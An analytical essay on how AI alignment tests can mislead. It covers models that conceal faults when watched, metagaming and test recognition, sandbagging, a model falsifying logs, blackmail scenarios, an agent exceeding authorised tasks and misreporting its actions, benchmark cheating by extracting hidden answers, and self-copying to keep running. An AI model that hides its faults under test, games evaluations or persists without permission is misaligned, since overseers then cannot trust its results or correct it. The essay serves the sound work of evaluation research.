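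5. Suppose that the developer reports nine failures before the pass. The chance of that sequence is 0.74⁹ × 0.26 = 0.0173 in the hopeful world and 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 in the bleak one. The hopeful world now has a probability of 0.0173 / 0.0560 = 31%, and the model is aligned with probability 0.31 × 0.69 = 21%.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
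| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 9 | 21% |
| 19 | 4% |
| Unknown | 35% |

Every row has the same test and the same average base rate. The number of failures matters because the base rate is unknown, so each failure is a reason to think that the developer's ideas are poor. If the base rate were known, the failures would be irrelevant, just as the rivals' scores are irrelevant to shrinkage when the prior is known. An outsider who hears only that a model passed cannot tell whether the developer succeeded on the first try or the twentieth.

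The effect is stronger if the ideas are more alike. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it is still aligned with probability 50%. But if the developer keeps trying until a model passes, that probability is only the base rate of 10%. The pass then gives no evidence of alignment, even though the developer never trained against the test.

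A developer can estimate the base rate, the share of candidate models that are aligned, from how many candidates fail the test. If 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass, the overall pass rate is 0.1 + 0.8 × the base rate, so a pass rate of 26% implies a base rate of 20%. With 100 candidates, the developer would expect about 26 passes if the base rate is 20% and about 10 if it is close to zero, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. If candidates are expensive and the developer has only five, the results usually can't distinguish them. The developer can still record which ideas produced the failures and try something different, instead of drawing blindly from the same list.

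### Which misaligned models get through

A single pass rate for misaligned models hides differences among them. Suppose 81% of candidates are crudely misaligned and pass 5% of the time, 9% conceal their misalignment and pass 95% of the time, and 10% are aligned and pass 90% of the time. The table follows 1,000 such candidates through one test and then through either of two further tests. One has the same blind spot as the first test. The other is weaker, since half of all misaligned models pass it, but concealing misalignment does not help a model pass.

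| | Before testing | After one test | After a second test with the same blind spot | After a different, weaker second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Crudely misaligned | 810 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Concealing | 90 | 85.5 | 81.2 | 42.8 |
| Share aligned | 10% | 42% | 49% | 56% |
| Concealers among the misaligned | 10% | 68% | 98% | 68% |

The first test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 42%, but it also raises the share of concealers from 9% to 40%. Concealers make up 68% of the remaining misaligned models, up from 10% before the test. This matters because a crudely misaligned model is likely to reveal its misalignment soon after release, while a concealer may behave well as long as people are watching.

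Training against the test can be seen as turning crude failures into concealed ones. If it converted all 810, then 855 of the 900 misaligned models would pass, and only 9.5% of the passing models would be aligned.

A model that passes both the first and second tests is aligned 49% of the time. Treating the tests' errors as independent would give 82%, because the first test's overall likelihood ratio of 6.4 would be applied twice. The second test's ratio is only about 1.4 among models that passed the first, because the first test has already removed most of the models that the second could catch. A third test of the same kind would slightly lower the share of aligned models, since concealers pass it more often than aligned models do. The weaker test adds more because its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

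### Pass rates from deliberately misaligned models

To calculate a likelihood ratio for a real test, a developer needs to know how often misaligned models pass it. The developer cannot measure this rate on its own candidates because it does not know which of them are misaligned. Researchers therefore train models, often called "model organisms", to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and see whether auditors find it.

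*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected a hidden objective in one such exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025). Four teams are too few for a reliable detection rate. Even if their results are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 99%. The exercise also had no benign models (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*), so it could not show how often auditors would accuse an aligned model.

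AuditBench is much larger, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues had an automated investigator, built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

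Suppose that a model passes if the investigator does not find its hidden behaviour, and that aligned models always pass. With the best tool, 42% of misaligned models pass, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. If 10% of models are aligned, a pass would raise the probability that a model is aligned to at most 21%. This probably underestimates what auditors could do now, since the investigator was a small model and had to name the behaviour, not just notice that something was wrong.

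The results depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Across tools, the average detection rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. This suggests that the tools share blind spots, although averages cannot show whether they missed the same individual models.

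Some tools did complement each other, so a test that does worse on average can still be worth adding. When the investigator could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it did slightly worse overall than with chat alone, at 30.9%. But it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone.

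In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging), and the other three were benign decoys with odd but harmless habits. A second team, which did not know which was which, classified only one of the five correctly in the first phase. It missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. In the second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

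Taken literally, the first phase gives a likelihood ratio of zero, because one of the two sandbagging models passed and none of the benign models did. Taylor and colleagues rightly say that so few models cannot support quantitative detection rates. The benign models were also decoys, included to cause false alarms, so ordinary aligned models should pass more often. But the result shows why a detection rate is not enough to judge a test. A test that flags every model catches all the misaligned ones, but the developer can't use it to distinguish them from aligned ones.

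### Whether the pass rates transfer

A developer that applies these pass rates to its own models has to assume that any misaligned ones would be about as easy to catch as the deliberately trained ones, but there are reasons to expect them to be harder to catch. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 deliberately trained models and found that narrow training leaves signs of the training subject in a model's activations. A model that became misaligned during broad, ordinary training might not have such signs.

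*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the training method affects success in finding a quirk from a model's internals. The researchers used seven methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and made the versions of each quirk about equally strong. Success still varied widely. It was often lower when the researchers had worked the quirk into the model's normal training, as might happen by accident in a real model, and lower still in most models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model.

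The bias can also go the other way. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that training a model to have a hidden behaviour often damages its other abilities. They retrained 80 published models with a gentler method that preserved more of those abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So some models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours may be harder to interpret than a misaligned model without this damage. The finding is a correlation for one tool and does not show that the damage itself hid the behaviour.

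Taylor and colleagues recognize that their game could make detection look either harder or easier than it would be with real models. Models trained directly to underperform may be harder to detect than ones that come to do so by accident. But a real model that plans its deception might resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which the trained models did not do. A developer therefore cannot assume that lowering the published detection rates by a safety margin gives a cautious estimate.

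A developer who is unsure how often misaligned models pass a test can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose that 10% of models are aligned, that aligned models pass 90% of the time, and that misaligned models pass either 10% or 70% of the time, which the developer thinks are equally likely. Misaligned models then pass 40% of the time on average, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and a model that passes has a 20% probability of being aligned. Calculating this probability separately for each pass rate gives 50% and 12.5%, which average to 31%. That is too high because a pass is evidence that the test is lenient, so the two rates are no longer equally likely.

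## Retraining until a release candidate passes

Developers rarely throw a large model away because it fails one test. They usually look for the cause, change the training and test again. At a frontier laboratory the cycle runs roughly like this:

1. Test several snapshots while training is under way.
2. Find a fault, such as a tendency to deceive users.
3. Change the training data, the rewards or the safeguards.
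4. Test the next snapshot for the same fault.
5. Release the model when no remaining fault seems serious enough to justify a delay.

A developer that retrains until a release candidate passes uses the test results to choose which changes to keep, even if the test questions never enter the training data. This differs from both discarding failed candidates and training directly on the test.

### The stopping-rule argument

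In 2025 a critic of the system card for Claude Opus 4, an earlier Anthropic model, argued that this cycle might not prevent the release of a misaligned model. The argument has five steps:

1. The developer runs much the same tests on one snapshot after another and uses the results to guide training.
2. It stops when enough of the tests pass, and releases that snapshot.
3. Every released model therefore passes, whatever it is really like.
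4. Some bad models would pass too. One kind recognises tests and behaves well in them. Another has learned to behave in the tested cases and keeps the fault elsewhere.
5. A pass is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless one knows how often such models would have got through.

The third step follows from the stopping rule, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. If bad models almost never passed, a pass would still be strong evidence under this rule, as in the odds calculation for a single test.

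The critic's best example was a test by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for scheming and deception in models. Apollo found so much of both in an early snapshot of Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even internally. Apollo did not test the released model, though Anthropic expected that a new test would have gone better. Anthropic would have expected this whether it had removed the fault or only the signs of it, because it had kept changing the model until its own tests looked better.

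Two co-authors replied. One said that the assessment relied mostly on adaptive techniques, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and less on fixed sets of questions. A model cannot pass a search by memorising a list of questions. The same co-author conceded that searches can have the same problem, because a developer could keep retraining until its best searches find nothing.

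The co-author added that Anthropic had recorded some faults without trying to fix them individually. One was that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. The team hoped that some general interventions would help, but it added no training examples based on the test because it did not understand the behaviour and thought such a fix would be too narrow. The co-author first said the same about the model's habit of taking drastic action on its own initiative, but then corrected this, saying that Anthropic had made some attempt to reduce the habit and doubting that this had much effect.

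Both co-authors also said that the assessment was not a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it was too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried.

That reply is weaker for newer models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the alignment assessment as one of four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained these models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that it may have underestimated evaluation awareness.

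The second co-author made a different point in the model's favour. If Opus 4 had been hiding bad aims, the team would probably have seen it slip at some point in development, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic scenarios. Testing many snapshots makes such slips easier to catch, but it is less helpful when a fault appears early and then disappears, because the test history doesn't show why it disappeared.

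Suppose that each round of retraining has a 20% chance of repairing a fault and a 5% chance of leaving it in place but making it undetectable by the test. Otherwise the test still detects the fault, and the developer retrains the model again. When the model finally passes, the probability that the fault is still there is 5 / (20 + 5) = 20%. If a model starts with ten such faults and they are independent, two remain on average, and the chance that at least one remains is 89%.

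The number of rounds matters only if some faults are harder to repair than others, just as failures before a first pass matter only when the base rate is unknown. Suppose half of all faults behave as above, and the other half have only a 2% chance of being repaired in each round, with the same 5% chance of being hidden. The chance that the fault is still there is then 31% if the first clean result comes after one round, and 54% if it comes after ten.

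### Three reasons why a fault disappears

A fault that no longer shows up after retraining may be fully repaired, repaired only on the tested cases, or hidden whenever the model recognises a test. All three give the same result on the original test, but two further tests can distinguish them. One uses new scenarios that the model can still recognise as tests. The other repeats the original scenarios in a form that the model takes for ordinary use.

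| What happened to the fault | Original test | New scenarios, recognisable as tests | Original scenarios, not recognised as tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repaired only on tested cases | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Hidden under test | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Anthropic later produced a clear example of the second row with the blackmail behaviour it had declined to patch in Opus 4. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a held-out alignment assessment. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, did improve the held-out results, although this material looked nothing like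 the tests.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have had perfect scores on the original blackmail tests. A narrow patch can lower the blackmail rate, so a perfect score does not show whether a model was repaired more broadly. Results on held-out tests are better evidence. In later work, Anthropic still found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript in other simulated workplaces. Some of these may be separate faults that the blackmail tests never measured, so they do not prove that the earlier repairs were narrow.

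*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) compares a late training snapshot of the reasoning model o3 with the released version. In one test, the model has to record values that exceed a permitted limit, and it can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. The late snapshot misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and the released model in 0.7%. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the task, which OpenAI calls metagaming, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned either to act well for good reasons or not to write down its thoughts about the grader. OpenAI is still working on a way to tell which, so the case can't yet be placed in the table.

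Results after alignment training were less favourable in two other tests. When OpenAI gave the model an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly between the two versions, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance, the misbehaviour measured in this test, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

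The third test in the table is the hardest to run because it requires keeping the model from recognising the scenario. One approach is to suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to the website All Things How, doing this to Claude Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding before release. This points toward the third row, but suppressing part of a model's activity can also disturb behaviour unrelated to recognising tests.

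### When models get better at recognising tests

Models can learn to recognise tests without any training on alignment. In a joint study in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tracked o3 through capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment-test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% at the start to 20.6% by the end. On capability tests the share stayed at zero, so the model was not just calling everything an alignment test.

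OpenAI checked whether longer reasoning explained the rise in metagaming, but in the log test metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives mattered more than length. In one test, reasoning about evaluation rose sharply over the training run when OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment, but not when scoring below that level would block it.

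During a release cycle, the same test can become weaker from one snapshot to the next as the model recognises it more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of the runs in which it does not recognise a test, and never in the others. If recognition rises from 2% to 20.6% of runs, measured misbehaviour falls from 49% to about 40%, although the model would behave no better in real use. During o3's capability training, however, misbehaviour stayed about as high or rose in many of the tests. The model was thinking about tests more often but had not yet learned to behave better in them.

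Later alignment training could teach a model to comply only when someone might be checking. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that training on observed behaviour cannot distinguish such a model from one that always complies. If two models behave identically in every episode that the developer scores, any training objective based on those scores gives them the same value. The developer finds some faults, trains them away and misses others, so each round selects for faults that escape detection. Baum and colleagues do not assume that the model has a secret goal, and they leave open which of the two kinds of model training tends to produce.

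Baum and colleagues apply this to a method that Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reducing scheming. The method reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 tests unlike those used in training, while explicit mentions of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. Apollo Research and OpenAI also found that the model acts covertly less often when it believes it is being tested. Baum and colleagues conclude that researchers should presume that such gains depend on the model recognising tests until someone rules this out.

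The numbers do not strongly support that presumption. If o3 never acted covertly when it mentioned a test, and its behaviour in other runs did not change, the extra mentions would have reduced covert actions only from 13.0% to about 12.7%. Test recognition could explain the rest of the drop only if the model recognised far more tests than it mentions. That is possible, and the written reasoning can't rule it out, but a real change in behaviour would also explain the drop.

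The general argument also depends on whether the model can tell scored episodes from unscored ones. If it can't, it has to behave the same way in both, so a test is a fair sample of its behavior in use. Baum and colleagues reply that relying on this is a bet against the model's abilities, and that models are getting better at telling the two apart. For a given release, the developer can at least measure how well the model distinguishes its tests from real traffic.

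### Repeated testing across generations

A developer usually builds the next model partly from the data, methods and code behind the last one, so a fault that passes one release gate undetected may carry over to the next model. Eicher (2026) treats this as an evolutionary process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*.

Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a true value to the world, v, and an apparent value on an alignment test, a. The correlation between v and a is ρ. A belief is deceptive if v is below zero and a is above zero. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score, F, is based on the average a of those beliefs. The simulation then copies models into the next generation with probability proportional to e^(βF), so a larger β means stronger selection on the test.

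If v and a are normally distributed around zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0) and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. After repeated selection, the average share was 34.7% with ρ = 0 and zero with a perfect test. The final share depended far more on how well the test tracked true value than on how strictly the simulated developers applied it. In this simplest version, the share stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% across all the values of β (the strength of selection) that Eicher tried.

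In another version, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. With 10% of beliefs from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%, which Eicher calls troubling. Selection probably caused only part of this apparent increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster also have a slightly negative value and a positive test signal, so they count as deceptive from the start.

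When Eicher let beliefs change at random between generations, test scores under strong selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value of the models did not improve. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and slightly lowered true value. Making the test track true value more closely over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points. Combining both measures with random belief changes reduced that share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear which combination was responsible.

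The simulation shows that faults can spread under repeated testing even if no model plans to deceive anyone, but it cannot tell us how fast this happens at a real laboratory. The beliefs are independent items with fixed values, the evaluators are all alike, and Eicher chose the starting distributions without fitting them to real models. The simulation also leaves out investigating faults and trying to repair them, which is the main thing real developers do between releases.

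### Tests held back until the end

The critic of the Opus 4 card wanted the developer to hold out some tests and run them only on the final model. In the earlier example, a fault remained in 20% of models that passed the test. Suppose a held-out test catches 70% of those remaining faults and never flags a repaired model. The fault then remains in 7% of models that pass both tests.

If a model fails the held-out test and the developer retrains with that test in mind, the test becomes part of the retraining cycle. In the worst case, it no longer catches any hidden faults, and the figure goes back to 20%. The critic recognised this and suggested consulting some tests much less often than others. A developer could also prepare several held-out tests and retire each one after using it to guide a repair. The reusable holdout is similarly limited in how much it can be used.

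A co-author said that Anthropic had not deliberately ignored any test until the end of Opus 4's development. When the team had relied heavily on one test during training, it gave more weight to others in its final judgment. This is a looser form of the same protection, and it depends on the team remembering correctly what influenced each decision.

A more recent experiment included this separation from the start. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents repair ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. In an automated version of the release cycle, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, seeing the results and trying again.

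The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score),

which is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. They then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method that made no progress on one of them got zero overall, however well it did on the rest. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them that another benchmark existed for each fault.

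On that hidden benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the unrepaired model for all ten faults. If the repairs had no effect outside the benchmarks the agents worked on, and each comparison was a coin toss, this would happen about one time in a thousand. The repairs therefore carried over, though this calculation does not show how much of each improvement carried over.

Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark. Because they had used that benchmark to choose, it could no longer serve as an unbiased test, so they ran the final test with Petri, the automated auditing program. Models repaired with the chosen methods did better than the unrepaired models for almost every fault and conversation length. When the agents could work on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so variety in the original tests mattered too.

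The experiment also shows how easily a search can benefit from noise in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three for its fault. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases. They also warn that the top score in their comparison with human researchers is too high because it is the best of about 150.

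Chen and colleagues then tried a more realistic task with weaker protection against selection bias. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The true gap is probably wider than seven points, because Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the snapshot's score on that same audit. The researchers rejected any version that became more aware of being evaluated, which guards against one way of gaming the audit but does not replace a held-out test.

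### Which snapshot the results describe

Outside testers help because they bring tests that the developer has not trained around, but only if they test the model that is released. Anthropic says that METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's own view of how well Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can automate AI research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR tested an early version of the later Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model.

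If a stronger early version is not capable enough to be dangerous, the weaker released version probably isn't either, so testing the early version is a cautious way to check for dangerous capabilities. The same reasoning doesn't apply to alignment, because later training might remove a bad tendency, hide it or create a new one. Apollo's result for the early snapshot of Opus 4 therefore didn't establish how aligned the released model was or set an upper limit on its faults.

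Developers also mix snapshots within a single result. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, which says Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 1,000 randomly chosen test transcripts from four snapshots (two partly trained, the final one, and a helpful-only one). If each supplied a quarter of the transcripts, only 250 came from the final snapshot. Finding no sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from one model would put its rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but with 250 transcripts the limit is about 1.2%.

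Recent documents vary in how closely each result matches the released system:

| Model | Result | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo's test for scheming | Early snapshot only |
| o3 | OpenAI's tests for metagaming | Late training snapshot and released model, with separate figures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Search for sandbagging | Four snapshots pooled, including the final one |
| Claude Opus 5 | Most results in the system card | Final snapshot with safeguards, unless otherwise noted |
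| Claude Opus 5.5 | Simulated influence campaign | Helpful-only variant |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR's test of AI research ability | Early version, stronger than the released model |

A developer can have good reasons to test a different version from the one it releases. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 for the influence campaign because testers learn little about a model's ability if it refuses the task. That result should not be used to estimate how often the released model would agree to help. OpenAI's separate figures for o3 are the most informative because readers can see what changed between the two versions.

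A test can lack independence even when the report names the snapshot tested. The essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the model's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An outside organisation that uses the same automated judge could have the same blind spots as the developer.

Information from outside the usual tests can also change the conclusion. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It did so because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than because of a failed alignment test.

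### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without checking with them.

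The model was worse in some ways, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that it had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. The same persistence may have made it more likely to continue without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it work through obstacles.

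OpenAI dropped a planned release of a more capable model because of its test results. This counts against the strongest version of the stopping-rule argument, in which a developer always finds some way to declare a pass. The tests can evidently catch faults that a model shows openly, but this case doesn't show how often they would miss a fault that appears only when the model doesn't detect that it is being checked.

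According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI plans to keep Astra's base model and train it further with reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6. If a later version passes the tests of honesty and authorisation that Astra failed, the training may have fixed the faults, or it may have taught the model to pass those tests. Passing new tests that played no part in the retraining would be much better evidence of a fix than passing the old ones.

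## Leaving out test runs because of how they went

Even when a report names the exact snapshot tested, its result may cover only some of the test runs. Evaluators often drop runs in which something went wrong, such as a crash or an attempt to cheat, and calculate the result from the rest. If the reason for dropping a run is related to how well the model would have done, the remaining runs no longer represent the whole test.

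### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

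| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks that the model completes by permitted means, given how often it cheats? |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long are the tasks that it completes in runs where it does not cheat? |
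| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing result by any means? |

None of these is the time horizon the model would have if it could not cheat. Suppose it attempts one task ten times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and six runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 20% if the six runs count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 80% if they count as successes. If cheating had been impossible, each of the six could have gone either way, so the success rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 80%. Discarding them gives the right answer only if the model would have solved the task in those runs as often as in the other four. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 50% is too high, because it would have solved the task less often in those runs.

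Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the time horizon. The estimate therefore depends on the remaining tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, because the result depends so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. The highest is also far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

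The standard rule suits a buyer who needs work done by permitted means. It is less suitable for a safety assessment, where it is safer to overestimate what a model can do than to underestimate it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, discarding a few runs should be less likely to leave a gap.

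### Dropping runs in which the model recognised a test

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download. To test whether Beam would weaken human control over it, Reflection AI ran 320 automated audits, 20 in each of 16 scenarios. Each scenario gives the model a routine job and an unrelated opportunity to misbehave, such as disabling its own scheduled shutdown. A second model simulates the environment and then grades the transcript from 1 (no violation) to 10 (complete violation).

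Reflection AI drops an audit if the judge finds that the model recognised it was being tested, the setup was invalid, the model never reached the decision point, or there is too little evidence of what happened. The misbehaviour rate is the share of the remaining audits graded 7 or higher.

Dropping audits in which the model recognised a test changes the mix of scenarios, though it seems sensible because good behaviour in a recognised test may not carry over to ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 blatant scenarios and 50 subtle ones, ten times each. The model recognises 80% of the blatant runs and 20% of the subtle runs as tests, and it never misbehaves in those. In the runs it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves in 30% of the blatant ones and 6% of the subtle ones.

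| | Blatant scenarios | Subtle scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs left after dropping recognised tests | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Runs with misbehaviour | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| Rate in all runs | 6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Rate in the runs left | 30% | 6% | 10.8% |
| Rate if the model never recognised a test | 30% | 6% | 18% |

Keeping every run gives a misbehaviour rate of 5.4%, which is too low because the model recognises the test in half of the runs and behaves better in those. Dropping those runs gives 10.8%, which is still too low because blatant scenarios, where the model misbehaves most, made up half of the test but only a fifth of the remaining runs.

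The evaluator can correct this by calculating the rate within each type of scenario and then averaging the rates with the original weights:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18%.

This assumes that, within each type, the runs in which the model recognised a test would have gone like the others if it hadn't recognised it. If the model would have misbehaved in 40% of the recognised blatant runs, the true overall rate would be 22%. The assumption would fail if planning to misbehave made a model think about who might be watching. Recognition would then be a collider, because both the scenario and the model's intentions would affect it. The method also needs some unrecognised runs of every type. If the model recognised every blatant run as a test, the evaluator would have no blatant runs to average, just as METR had no data for some long tasks.

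Even with the right weights, the correction can only remove recognition that the judge detects. If the judge detects half of the runs in which the model recognised the test, and the model doesn't mention recognising it in the others, the corrected rate is 7.7% instead of 18%. Reflection AI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Dropping recognised tests can also make the rate too high. If the model recognised 20% of the blatant runs and 80% of the subtle ones, the remaining runs would have a misbehaviour rate of 25.2%. The error can distort comparisons between models too. A model that behaved the same way when unaware but never recognised a test would score 18%, and would look worse than the first model, which scored 10.8%. In other safety tests, Beam mentioned being tested much less often than Inkling 1T, a rival open model, so the filter may remove different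 shares of the two models' audits.

### What the exclusions could change for Beam

Beam's reported rates are zero for resisting shutdown and for subverting oversight, 0.1 for tampering with evaluations, and 0.3 for unauthorised persistence (keeping itself running without permission). These must be fractions, not percentages, because a single case in the 60 persistence audits would already be a rate of 1.7%.

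All the persistence cases came from one of the three persistence scenarios, in which Beam copied itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish its job. If Reflection AI dropped no persistence audits, the overall rate of 30% means that Beam misbehaved in about 18 of that scenario's 20 audits and in none of the other 40. If the filter had removed half of the audits in the other two scenarios and none in this one, the same 18 cases would have given a rate of 45%. The description of the audits gives no count of those dropped, so readers cannot tell how much the exclusions affected the rates.

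The other grounds for exclusion can also depend on the model's behaviour. A model that hides what it did may leave too little evidence to judge, so dropping those audits could favour models that conceal their misbehaviour. If audits that never reach the decision point are dropped, the rate measures how often a model misbehaves when it has the chance. Even among the remaining audits, a low rate can be misleading. Reflection AI warns that several comparison models scored zero in the self-copying scenario only because they did not notice that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

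Selection can also happen within an audit, because the auditing model can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try again. If a model misbehaves in 5% of attempts, an auditor that can try ten times will find misbehaviour about 40% of the time. Retrying is useful for finding faults but does not measure how often they occur. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removes the ability to go back from Petri, the auditing program that Reflection AI used, mainly to avoid picking which branch of the conversation to score.

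### Checking only the tasks that models fail

The same error can occur with tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 software problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

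In 49 of these, the tests required particular details of the code and could reject correct solutions. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention. The other seven had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 problems audited, not to all of SWE-bench Verified. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so they are overrepresented in a sample of failures. The audit identified 82 faulty problems, which is 16.4% of the full 500. Most of the 362 problems it did not examine probably have tests that accept correct solutions, since o3 solved them consistently. But o3 may have memorised some of the answers, and tests that accept wrong solutions would be more common among problems that models pass.

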